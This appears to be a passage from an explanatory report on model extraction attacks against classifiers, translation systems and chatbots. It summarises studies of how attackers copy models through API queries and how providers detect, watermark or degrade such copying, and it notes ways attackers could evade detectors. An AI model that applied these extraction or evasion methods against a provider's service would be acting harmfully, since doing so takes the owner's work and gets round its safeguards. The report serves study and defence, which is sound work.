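| SST-2 sentiment | 67,349 | 1 bit | 8.4 kilobytes |
| MNLI inference | 392,702 | 1.6 bits | 78 kilobytes |
| SQuAD spans | 87,599 | 12.8 bits | 140 kilobytes |
| English–German translation | 4,468,840 | 375 bits | 210 megabytes |

These limits apply to hard labels. Probabilities can carry more information, but Krishna and colleagues found that their copied classifiers did almost as well without them.

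A larger output can give the copy more information per query, so restricting the outputs should, by itself, make the attacker's task harder. Still, the sentiment copy performed nearly as well as the original model after training on answers that would fit on a few pages of text. If restricted outputs help, it must be because the copy has less to learn or because the answers contain less arbitrary variation.

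A small set of outputs might still help directly in two ways, though both are inferences from how the models work. First, a classifier makes one decision per input, while a text generator makes a long series of them. A copy that matches the victim on 98% of its word choices would reproduce a 25-word translation exactly about 60% of the time (0.98²⁵), and a 500-word essay almost never. This matters less if the attacker wants good translations rather than identical ones.

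The other is that a copy with few options will often be right by luck. This raises its score without making it a better copy, so a fair comparison between tasks has to subtract the score that guessing would achieve. The next table does this for the copies that Krishna and colleagues made from Wikipedia text and for the copy of Bing's translator that Wallace and colleagues made. The baseline is 50% for sentiment, a third for inference, 62.1% for BoolQ (always answering "yes") and roughly zero for the other two tasks.

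| Task | Limit per answer | Victim | Copy | Share of score kept | Share of margin over baseline kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (Bing) | 375 bits | 32.9 BLEU | 32.4 BLEU | 98% | 98% |
| SST-2 | 1 bit | 93.1% | 91.4% | 98% | 96% |
| SQuAD | 12.8 bits | 90.6 F1 | 86.1 F1 | 95% | 95% |
| MNLI | 1.6 bits | 85.8% | 77.8% | 91% | 85% |
| BoolQ | 1 bit | 76.1% | 66.8% | 88% | 34% |

The ranking of the tasks does not follow the size of their outputs. The tasks with the largest and smallest outputs are both at the top of the table, and another task with the smallest output is at the bottom. BoolQ's copy looks only a little worse than MNLI's before the baseline is subtracted, but subtracting it shows that the copy kept a third of what the victim model had learned. With 50 times as many queries, it kept about three quarters.

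These attacks differed in their metrics (BLEU, F1 or accuracy) and training as well as their outputs. The translation copy learned from millions of real sentences, while the others learned from altered or meaningless text but started from a pretrained model. The BERT attacks can at least be compared at similar numbers of queries. The SST-2 copy kept 92% of its victim's margin with about 6,700 queries, the SQuAD copy kept 80% with about 8,800, and the BoolQ copy kept 34% with slightly more than either.

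BoolQ is also hard to learn from correct answers. When Krishna and colleagues trained BERT-large on a tenth of BoolQ's real questions, it scored 63.3%, barely better than always answering "yes". Training on half of the questions, about 4,700, raised the score to 69.9%. On SST-2, a model trained on a tenth of the real sentences scored 90.4%. A tenth of BoolQ is far fewer examples than a tenth of SST-2, but even BoolQ's full training set, which is larger than a tenth of SST-2, produced a model that was wrong almost a quarter of the time. The difficulty of the task seems to matter far more than the number of possible answers.

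### Answers that the input nearly fixes

A model can have an unlimited number of possible outputs and still be predictable. The standard measure of this is conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the output that remains once the input is known. For a single input x, it is

H(Y | x) = −Σ p(y | x) log₂ p(y | x)

where the sum runs over the possible outputs y. The conditional entropy of a whole dataset is the average over its inputs.

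If human translators turn "Vielen Dank" into three English phrases equally often, the entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and even a perfect copy can guess the next translation correctly only a third of the time. If a translation system uses one of the phrases 90% of the time and the other two 5% each, the entropy is 0.57 bits, and the best guess is right 90% of the time.

Low entropy on the victim's side also makes each answer more informative. Information theory gives a simple account of how much one answer can teach:

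information about the victim = attacker's uncertainty before seeing the answer − victim's own randomness

Suppose the copy assigns equal probability to four translations of a sentence, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. If the victim always gives the same translation, one answer removes all of that uncertainty. If the victim instead outputs one of the four at random each time, the copy's probabilities are already correct, and another answer adds no useful information. The size of an output is therefore a poor guide to its value for copying, because some of the bits may be noise.

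In their trial on TED talks, Wallace and colleagues had the victim model pick the most probable word at every step, so it always translated a given sentence the same way, which human translators would not do.

A translation model settles on one way of translating something, and Zhou and colleagues found that it also keeps closer to the source's word order than human translators do. One of their English sentences begins "For more than 30 years, Josef Winkler has been writing from the heart". The model's German version, which a copy can learn almost phrase by phrase, starts with the 30 years and translates "from the heart" literally. The human version starts with Winkler and uses an idiom about writing one's troubles off one's soul.

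Zhou and colleagues also tested the effect of variation more directly. They used one English–German model as the teacher, changed only its method of selecting words, and trained the same kind of student on each set of translations. Complexity is their version of conditional entropy, averaged over source words. The distance column shows how far the word choices differ from those of human translators.

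| How the teacher chose words | Complexity | Distance from human translations | Student's BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, according to their probabilities | 3.62 | 3.35 | 6.6 |
| At random from the ten most probable | 2.41 | 2.93 | 14.6 |
| Always the most probable | 1.96 | 2.96 | 18.9 |
| Beam search for the best sentence | 1.90 | 2.95 | 19.5 |

The gap between 6.6 and 19.5 exaggerates the effect of variation, because fully random choices also moved the translations further from the human ones. Comparing beam search with choosing among the ten most probable words is fairer, because the two methods produced translations about equally close to human ones. The student still scored five points higher when it learned from the beam search translations, which varied less. It scored 11.4 when it learned from human translations.

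This is the clearest evidence that predictable outputs make a model easier to copy, but it comes from students that write all the words of a sentence at once, which makes them unusually sensitive to variation. The weakest of these students learned best from a small teacher with simple translations, while the strongest learned best from a large teacher whose translations were more varied but closer to human ones.

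For ordinary translation models, which write one word at a time, the benefit may be small. Zhou and colleagues trained a series of these models, each on the previous one's translations. The translations became simpler over the first few rounds, and after six rounds a weak student model trained on them had gained about 2 BLEU. The word-by-word models themselves scored about the same throughout.

That fits the trial on TED talks, where the copy learned faster than its victim but did not end up better. In Kim and Rush's experiments, however, small student models that generated text word by word gained from a teacher's simpler translations. Predictable answers seem to help mainly when the copy is weak or has little data. The copies of commercial translation systems were large models trained on millions of examples, so they may have needed this help less.

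Krishna and colleagues found similar evidence in question answering. Copies learned more from nonsense questions on which separately trained victim models agreed. The input and the task largely determine the answers to those questions. The type of output stayed the same, so the experiment is evidence that predictability itself makes a model easier to copy, separately from the number of possible outputs.

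### How unpredictable is open-ended text?

Free text leaves more room for variation than translation does. When Gudibande and colleagues asked ChatGPT the same thing twice, the second answer shared only 49.2% of its single words with the first. Two translation models that Wallace and colleagues trained separately scored 62.1 BLEU against each other, even though BLEU is a stricter measure that also requires runs of up to four words to match. The outputs of two different translation models were therefore more alike than two answers from ChatGPT.

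But free text is much less varied than the nominal ceiling of 15 bits per token suggests. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured what they call the branching factor, which is the effective number of next tokens a model is choosing between at each step. A branching factor of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were tossing a coin for every token. Taking the base-2 logarithm converts it to bits:

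| Model and task | Branching factor | Bits per token | Bits per 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal ceiling | 32,768 | 15 | 375 |
| Base model writing stories | 4.05 | 2.0 | 50 |
| The same model after training as an assistant | 2.17 | 1.1 | 28 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct reasoning about science exam questions | 1.28 | 0.4 | 9 |

The exam figure was measured with a setting that favours the most probable words, so it is not strictly comparable with the others. All the measurements also leave out the least probable words. Even so, the assistant's story has less than a tenth of the nominal variation.

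Much of the reduction comes from training the model as an assistant, usually by fine-tuning it on good answers and then on people's preferences. Yang and colleagues found that this training divided the branching factor by two to five across several tasks. The drop could be much larger at the start of an answer, from 12 to 1.2 in one case. The branching factor also tended to fall as the answer went on, even when the prompt was a string of random characters.

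Translation and free text therefore differ only in degree. A chatbot that nearly always opens the same way and then follows a familiar structure is partly predictable, and a copy should be able to learn those patterns. But at the story-writing rate, a 500-token answer still contains hundreds of bits of unpredictability, so a copy has little chance of reproducing it word for word.

Predictable wording is also not enough to make the content easy to copy. When Gudibande and colleagues trained LLaMA on a broad range of ChatGPT's answers, LLaMA's score on a multiple-choice exam did not improve. This was despite each question having only four options, and the branching factor of 1.28 suggests that the reasoning behind an assistant's answer varies little too. ChatGPT may have answered such questions quite consistently, but the copy could not learn those answers from ChatGPT's answers to other questions.

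### A narrow range of inputs and skills

Every query on a narrow task trains the copy on what the test will measure, while most queries on a broad task do not. This is probably the main reason that narrow imitation of ChatGPT raised LLaMA's score on factual questions and broad imitation lowered it, though the broad data also had longer answers in a different style.

Gudibande and colleagues' broad data was very diverse. When they compared each request with the most similar other request in the collection, the BLEU score averaged 8%, versus 61% for a widely used set of training instructions. In their sample, 31% of requests asked ChatGPT to write something, 16% were general questions, 16% were about programming and 8% asked for ideas. The narrow examples, by contrast, all asked for short facts.

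The copies of ChatGPT learned some things from the broad data much faster than others. These scores show how closely the copy's answers matched ChatGPT's as the amount of training text grew:

| Trait | No imitation | 20 million tokens | 80 million | 150 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% |
| Adds a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% |
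| Shared single words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 |

The copies also became less toxic as they learned to decline the kinds of requests that ChatGPT declined, but their knowledge and programming ability did not improve.

A plausible explanation is that ChatGPT's tone appears in nearly all of the tens of thousands of answers used to train the copy, while a particular fact may appear in only one. If so, the range of a model's behaviour matters more than the form of its output, since a copy can learn a simple habit from open-ended text but may fail to learn a large body of knowledge from short answers. Gudibande and colleagues did not test this explanation by varying how often a fact appeared.

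The other experiments mostly fit this explanation. Sun and colleagues' copies of language-model judges had only ten possible scores, but the judges assessed answers on many subjects, and the copies often gave different scores from the judges. Translation also covers many subjects, but the same words and grammar recur across them, and the attackers collected 4.5 million examples.

An experiment could separate the effect of range from that of output format by asking one chatbot the same questions but requesting a single letter, a short phrase or a full explanation. The attacker would train a separate copy of the same base model on each kind of answer, using the same number of answers each time, and give every copy the same test. Liu and colleagues' comparison of short and full answers came close to this, but their base model seems to have had little left to learn from either.

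### Rank: a theoretical measure of what there is to learn

Learning theory can describe more precisely how much a copy has to learn. Liu and Moitra (2024) proved in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* that an attacker can efficiently copy any language model of low rank, however many texts the model can produce.

Suppose a model writes texts of a fixed length, and every text is split at the same point into a beginning and an ending. A table has a column for each possible beginning and a row for each possible ending, and each cell gives the probability of that ending after that beginning. The rank is the smallest number of columns whose weighted sums can produce all the others. Liu and Moitra require the rank to stay below some limit S wherever the texts are split.

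A toy model might write 100 letters, each either a or b, choosing a with probability 0.9 after an a and 0.2 after a b. It can produce 2¹⁰⁰ different texts, or about 10³⁰. But only the last letter affects what comes next, so all beginnings that end in a have identical columns, as do all those that end in b, and the rank is 2. An attacker who knew this could copy the model by finding out what follows one beginning of each kind.

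In Liu and Moitra's version of the attack, the attacker submits a beginning and receives a random continuation, without any probabilities. The attacker does not know in advance which beginnings are alike. The method works roughly as follows:

1. For each length, sample many beginnings and choose at most S of them as references. Mixtures of the references' continuations must come close to matching the continuations of almost any other beginning.
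2. To write a text, represent what the copy has written so far as a weighted mixture of references. The mixture gives the probabilities for the next letter.
3. Draw a letter, then convert the mixture into one of references that are one letter longer.
4. Correct the new weights before continuing.

Without the correction, small errors could multiply at every step and grow exponentially with the length of the text. Liu and Moitra choose the mixture with weights of limited size that is closest in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Apart from a small approximation error, this correction never moves the mixture further from the true distribution in KL divergence, so errors add up instead of multiplying.

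They proved that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the rank, the size of the alphabet, the length of the text and the accuracy required. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so the attacker needs to see only a tiny fraction of them. Polynomial growth can still mean an impractically large number of queries, and the theorem does not give a query count for any real system.

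Liu and Moitra suggest rank as a rough measure of how hard a model is to steal. In the terms used here, rank seems closest to the range of a model's behaviour, because it counts the basic patterns of continuation an attacker has to learn. They proved that low rank makes copying feasible, but not that high rank makes it hard.

A restricted output can also be hard to learn when the attacker cannot choose the inputs. Suppose a model reads 100 random bits, reports whether a secret subset of them contains an odd number of ones, and is wrong 10% of the time. The output is a single bit, the input nearly determines it, and the rank is low. Yet computer scientists believe that no efficient method can learn such functions, called noisy parities, from random examples alone.

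An attacker who can choose the inputs has a much easier job. They can send an input with a one in the first position and zeros everywhere else. Sending it 25 times would average out the errors, and the most common answer would show whether that position belongs to the secret subset. Doing this for every position would take 2,500 queries. Choosing the right inputs also mattered in the MNLI attack.

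### Do real language models have low rank?

Low-rank models include hidden Markov models, an early kind of language model that moves between a limited number of hidden states and outputs a word at each one. Hidden Markov models are too simple to produce meaningful prose, so the theorem may not apply to modern systems.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for a similar pattern in real language models. They replaced the probabilities in the table with logits, the scores that a model computes before converting them into probabilities. Across a range of open models, they approximated large samples of the logit table well with a low-rank one. The pattern was absent at the start of training and appeared early in pretraining.

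They then used the pattern to answer a prompt without sending it to the model. They expressed the prompt as a weighted combination of unrelated prompts, sent those instead, and combined the resulting logits to choose each word. This produced coherent text even when the unrelated prompts were nonsense. It may help explain why attackers can learn from gibberish, because a model's responses to meaningless inputs seem to share some structure with its responses to real ones. But Golowich and colleagues did not train a BERT copy or test that explanation.

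Earlier guarantees did not cover real models, whose logit tables are only approximately low rank. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) gave an efficient algorithm for copying such models. The algorithm needs an API that returns the logits of every possible next token, so it would not work on services that return only text, such as the translation systems.

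As the allowed rank d increases, the measured approximation error also falls much more slowly than the proof requires. The proof requires the error to fall in proportion to 1/d raised to some large power, but in a model with about a billion parameters, it fell in proportion to about 1/d^0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes a rank 1,024 times as high.

A simplified version of the algorithm worked on a very small model that writes children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, the copy produced readable but clumsy sentences, including one about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper". Golowich and colleagues present their theorem as the first complete learning guarantee for a plausible model of modern language models. The theorem weakens the case that models producing free text are impossible to copy in principle, but it gives little indication of whether an attacker would have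 the resources to copy one.

None of this work shows that translation systems have lower rank than chatbots. Comparing their ranks would directly test whether translation is easier to copy because there is less to learn.

### Success that is easy to score

Scoring the copy can help the attacker choose between training methods and decide when to stop, although it does not change what the copy learns from a given set of answers. If the victim is a sentiment classifier, the attacker can set aside some of its answers and count how often the copy matches them. This count is less useful for essays, because a difference in wording may not mean the copy is worse.

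Ease of scoring also affects which attacks researchers try. Jegorova, Kaul and colleagues (2021) found in *Survey*, a review of how machine learning models leak information, that research on model extraction had focused mainly on classification and prediction. They called the extraction of generative models unexplored and knew of no published demonstration. They overlooked the previous year's attack on translation systems, but their general observation was fair. Most early successes involved restricted outputs partly because researchers had hardly tested anything else.

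When success is hard to score, a poor copy can look like a good one. Crowdworkers and GPT-4, for example, overrated the imitations of ChatGPT. To avoid this, Gudibande and colleagues recommend expert judges and harder prompts, which cost more than comparing labels.

Translation is in between, because BLEU scores a translation by its matching words and can miss a small error that matters a great deal. In one of the attacks by Wallace and colleagues, a sentence about dying in a temperature of over 102°F was translated into German as over 22°C, which is mild, though nearly every other word was right. A copy that occasionally made such mistakes could still score within half a point of the original, so a half-point gap in BLEU is weaker evidence of a good copy than an equally small gap in a classifier's accuracy.

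## Which defences were tested on these tasks, and what did they cost?

The owner of a model can refuse suspicious queries, mark the answers so that a copy is easier to identify later, or change the answers so that a copy learns less from them. With any of these, honest users may get a refusal or a worse answer. The change that burdens them least, hiding the probabilities, made little difference to the attacks on BERT classifiers.

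### Spotting nonsense queries

Krishna and colleagues tried to detect their own attack. They trained a classifier on the victim model's internal vectors and output scores to distinguish real MultiNLI or SQuAD examples, which stood in for honest queries, from their altered Wikipedia queries. The API would give a random answer to any query the classifier flagged, so the attacker would learn nothing from it.

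They then tested the classifier on two kinds of fake query that it had not seen in training. These are its accuracies:

| Task | Wikipedia queries | Random words | Real examples with shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 99.3% | 99.1% | 87.4% |
| SQuAD | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

If the detector's error rate were the same on real and fake queries, 99.3% accuracy would still mean that seven in every thousand honest MultiNLI queries got a random answer.

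The bigger problem is that the classifier detects unusual text, which honest customers might also send, such as slang, medical notes or badly scanned documents. Krishna and colleagues therefore recommend this defence only for tasks where attackers cannot easily collect real inputs, such as inference and question answering. That rules out sentiment analysis, since anyone can find reviews online. They also warn that an attacker could design nonsense text to fool the classifier.

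A victim model that can return "no answer" rejects many of the nonsense queries without a separate classifier, but the attacker can see which queries it rejected and discard them.

### Looking at groups of queries

A sentence from Wikipedia is an unremarkable thing to send to an API, but 1,500 of them in a row might look odd. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, use this idea to detect attacks made of natural text. They turn each query into a vector and compare a group of new queries with a group of past queries known to be honest:

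score = average similarity within the old group + average similarity within the new group − 2 × average similarity between the groups

If both groups come from the same source, the three averages are about equal and the score is close to zero. The alarm threshold comes from comparing many pairs of honest groups, and is set at a score that only 5% of the pairs exceed. The method needs no examples of attacks.

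They tested it on 14 combinations of attack and honest traffic, including Krishna and colleagues' queries and the filtered Wikipedia sentences of Dai and colleagues' MeaeQ attack. With groups of 1,500 queries, the false alarm rate was 0.3%. The detection rate depended on how much of the group came from the attacker:

| Attacker's share of the group | Groups detected |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
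| 25% or more | 100% |

The detector needed large groups of queries. In a test on five of the combinations, it caught 74.4% of groups of 1,500 queries when 5% of the queries were attack queries, but only 1.2% of groups of 100 with the same share.

An attacker with a small budget could probably still copy a classifier despite this defence. Dai and colleagues needed 536 queries to make a copy that agreed with an SST-2 classifier 86.5% of the time. An attacker sending 15 queries per group, or 1% of the traffic, would send that many within 36 groups. Liu, Guo and Dong did not test attackers who sent less than 5% of the traffic.

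In tests on SST-2, an attacker who chose queries resembling honest traffic reduced detection at a 5% share from 84% to between 70% and 78%. This also lowered the copy's accuracy from 76.4% to about 67%, although a better attacker might evade the detector with a smaller loss of accuracy.

The false alarm rate of 0.3% is probably optimistic. The honest queries in the test usually came from the same dataset as the ones used to set the threshold, so honest users of an SST-2 classifier were assumed to send it SST-2 sentences. A customer who sent it news articles might look much like an attacker. The past queries also have to be free of attack queries, because the false alarm rate rose to 62.7% when attack queries made up 5% of them.

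Liu and colleagues tried the same method on groups of 50 queries in the October 2026 benchmark of six attacks on general-purpose models. The method caught every group from QEDKS, an attack that generates its questions from templates and follow-ups, but none from SeqKD, whose queries came mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Two older detectors each caught at most 5% of the SeqKD groups. The benchmark provides little evidence about false alarms because it used only four honest groups to measure them.

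### Planting wrong answers

If detection fails, the owner may still want to prove that someone copied the model. In a defence tested by Krishna and colleagues, the owner's API gives wrong answers to a random 0.1% of queries and keeps a record of them. A neural network can memorise arbitrary examples, so a copy trained on these answers should repeat some of the mistakes. An honest user would get one extra wrong answer per thousand queries, a small increase for a natural language inference model that already gets about 142 wrong.

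With as many queries as the victim had training examples, this gave about 393 planted answers for MultiNLI and 88 for SQuAD. The table shows how often each copy repeated them. An epoch is one pass through the training data. The unmarked copy was trained on the victim's normal answers to the same queries.

| Victim's answers | Unmarked copy | Marked copy, 3 epochs | Marked copy, 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
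| MultiNLI, probabilities | 2.8% | 52.8% | 87.2% |
| MultiNLI, hard labels | 1.0% | 55.1% | 94.6% |
| SQuAD, exact match | 0.0% | 5.7% | 74.7% |

After three epochs of training, the watermark gives strong evidence of copying on MultiNLI, but on SQuAD the marked copy repeated only about five of the 88 planted answers. The owner cannot make the attacker train for longer, and the attacker has a reason to stop early because training for ten epochs made the copies slightly less accurate on real questions.

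Planted answers do not stop anyone from making a copy, and the owner can check for them only if the attacker lets others query the copy. A spammer who uses the copy privately to test messages would not be caught this way. Someone running a rival service could evade the check by training the copy further on other queries, or by having it give random answers to any query used in the attack.

The method also depends on the attacker sending many queries. With 536 queries and a 0.1% rate, there is a 58% chance (0.999⁵³⁶) that the attacker receives no planted answer. The owner could plant more, but honest users would then get more wrong answers too.

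### Watermarks in generated text

In 2022 Xuanli He and colleagues proposed lexical watermarking, which they tested on translation among other tasks. The provider replaces certain words with synonyms according to a secret rule. A copy trained on the translations learns to use the same synonyms, so the owner can check whether a suspect model uses them more often than chance would explain. The translations stay roughly correct, though a synonym may fit the sentence less well. An attacker who suspects a watermark could swap synonyms at random before training.

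Xuandong Zhao and colleagues published GINSEW in 2023 and also tested it on translation. GINSEW hides the mark in the model's word probabilities instead, raising and lowering them slightly in a wave pattern with a secret frequency. The owner then looks for a wave of that frequency in the suspect model's outputs.

Liu and colleagues tested GINSEW and Radioactivity on a general-purpose model. Radioactivity is a watermark that makes the model favour certain words depending on the preceding words. For each attack, they trained one copy on normal answers and one on marked answers. A higher GINSEW score means a stronger signal. The Radioactivity score is a p-value, the probability of seeing such a strong signal by chance, so a lower score means a stronger signal.

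| Attack | GINSEW score × 10²⁰: unmarked / marked | Radioactivity p-value: unmarked / marked |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 1.4 / 2.0 | 0.36 / 0.32 |
| QEDKS | 0.06 / 1.5 | 0.00000003 / 0.00000003 |
| SODA | 2.8 / 0.8 | 0.03 / 0.18 |

None of the three methods reliably identified marked copies. Marking clearly raised the QEDKS copy's GINSEW score, but the unmarked SODA copy scored higher, so no single threshold could separate marked copies from unmarked ones. All the GINSEW scores were also practically zero. Radioactivity gave overwhelming evidence of a watermark in a QEDKS copy trained without watermarked outputs. ADFP found no meaningful signal in any copy.

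These results come from 1,000 queries to a chat model. The benchmark did not test the same watermarks on translation, where they might do better because an attacker collects millions of answers.

The paper used its 508 multiple-choice questions to test a way of detecting copies without a watermark. The method relies on copies agreeing with the victim more often than other models do. In 10 of 12 comparisons between a copy and a model that was not a copy, the copy agreed less often. A model from Mistral, a different company, agreed with the victim more often than two of the three copies did. The copies may have learned too little from the victim for this test to detect them.

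### Translations that mislead the copy

Wallace and colleagues tried to make the victim's translations less useful for training. When a model trains on a translation, it computes a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction in which to adjust each parameter. Their defence looks for a translation that is nearly as good as the original but whose gradient points in a different direction. For each sentence, the victim does the following:

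1. **Translate normally.** Call the result y, and the gradient it would produce in the copy g.
2. **Generate 100 alternatives.** The victim produces 20 with each of five methods, including beam search and random sampling.
3. **Discard the poor ones.** An alternative stays only if its BLEU score against y is above a threshold of 70, 80 or 90.
4. **Pick the most misleading one.** For each remaining alternative, compute its gradient g̃ and the angle between g and g̃, and return the alternative with the largest angle.

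The victim system has no access to the copy's parameters, so it estimates the gradients with ten stand-in models saved at different stages of training. If no alternative translation passes the threshold, or the largest angle is small, the victim system returns the original translation.

The changes can be tiny. For a sentence about other places in the country having similar rooms, the alternatives included "other sites" and "another place".

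In a test on German–English TED talks, the defence lowered the copy's score by 1.8 BLEU points, from 34.5 to 32.7, and the victim's by 0.8, from 34.6 to 33.8. This widened the victim's lead from 0.1 to 1.1 points. Offering a worse translation system instead would have lowered both scores equally.

The defence had a larger effect on the copy's agreement with its victim. Inter-system BLEU fell from 69.7 to 63.9 at a threshold of 90, 57.8 at 80 and 53.5 at 70. At the two lower thresholds, the copy was less like its victim than a separately trained Transformer would be. The defence is therefore more useful against someone who wants to find the victim's mistakes than against a commercial rival, who may be satisfied with 32.7 BLEU.

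The defence also requires a lot of computing. With 100 alternatives and ten stand-in models, each sentence, including those from honest users, could need up to 1,000 gradient calculations. Wallace and colleagues tested the defence only on a copy with the victim's architecture and training sentences. That copy's gradients were probably close to those of the stand-in models, so a copy with a different design might be harder to mislead.

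### Does a restricted output also restrict the defender?

Wallace and colleagues' defence relies on a sentence having many acceptable translations. A sentiment classifier that returns hard labels can't vary its output in this way, because if the right answer is "positive", the only alternative is wrong. An extractive question answerer can vary its output slightly, for example by returning "the Ottoman forces" instead of "Ottoman forces", but most other stretches of the passage would be wrong.

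A provider can mark a copy with a few wrong labels, but would probably need a great many to make the copy much worse. In Sen and Saffari's experiment on SQuAD 2.0, replacing half of the training answers with random ones lowered BERT's F1 score on answerable questions by less than five points. No provider could give honest users wrong answers half the time for so small an effect. Wrong answers designed to mislead might do more damage than random ones, but honest users would still receive them.

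Restricted outputs may also have helped attackers because they leave the API's owner little to change except which queries to answer. This is an inference from how the defences work, since none of these studies compared the same defence on restricted and free outputs.

Owners have more options when a model produces free text. The defence in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) relies on a chatbot picking its words partly at random. Normally, 50 accounts that ask the same question get 50 different answers, and that variety is useful for training a copy. Under the defence, the random numbers depend on the question's topic and on how many times the account has asked about it. Two accounts asking about a topic for the first time get the same random numbers, so their answers to the same question are similar or identical. One person asking twice still gets two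 independent answers, with the same probabilities as without the defence.

In the simplest version of the defence, all the accounts receive identical sets of answers, so the attacker gains nothing from having more than one. With K accounts that send T queries each, the usual bound on the gap between the copy's training error and its true error is proportional to 1/√(KT). Under the defence, the bound is proportional to 1/√T, so it is about seven times larger for 50 accounts.

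They tested this by training small models on answers from a large Qwen model:

| Test | Small model | Before training | Normal answers | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
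| Programming (HumanEval) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The defence removed between a fifth and a little under half of the small models' gains. The attacker in this test asked ten versions of every question, and would presumably have lost much less by asking each once. An honest research group that sends the same questions from many accounts would also get less varied answers.

This defence would not protect a classifier that always returns its most probable label or a translation system that always returns its best translation, because neither has any randomness to share.

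Liu and colleagues tested three ways of altering free text. ADS steers the victim towards words that should make a copy worse, DOGe retrains part of the model to produce answers that teach badly, and Trace Rewriting has a language model rewrite each answer before the user sees it. These are the copies' average accuracies on six tests:

| Attack | Normal answers | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
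| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

Most of the changes are about a point or less. The QEDKS copy is the best test because it was the only one that had already moved closer to the victim. For that copy, ADS lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and similarity to the victim from 0.142 to −0.074, while DOGe slightly raised both. The benchmark did not measure how much worse the altered answers were for honest users.

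### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic claims the largest success, in defending its own service. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cites "early evidence" that the company's new methods have cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90% to 99%. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the company also says that attackers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer tokens of Claude's reasoning, which is the same range expressed as a ratio.

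The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes measures that mainly protect the reasoning Claude writes before it answers, which Anthropic considers the most valuable training data. Anthropic controls how reasoning data moves between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it, and penalises persistent offenders with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. The company says the classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1% and that it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

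Detecting campaigns on a large scale probably requires combining evidence from many accounts. The campaigns Anthropic described in February involved over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or fewer than 700 per account on average. A detector that needed 1,500 queries from a single account would have missed most of these accounts.

Anthropic's own figure of 90% to 99% measures the data that attackers collected, not the quality of the models they trained on it. The company can count only the extraction it knows about, so the figure might miss attackers who got around the new measures. A large cut in data may also harm a copy less than one would expect. Krishna and colleagues' copy of a sentiment classifier lost less than two points of accuracy when they used 90% fewer queries, although copying a reasoning model probably takes far more data.

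OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an even larger improvement from an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover the hidden reasoning behind an earlier answer. Their average success rate fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with its updated safeguards. These percentages are not comparable with Anthropic's figure, because they come from a controlled comparison of attack attempts and Anthropic's is an estimate from real traffic.

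Hiding the reasoning would have done little to stop the earlier attacks on sentiment classifiers and translation systems, because those attackers needed only the label or the translation, which the provider has to show every customer.
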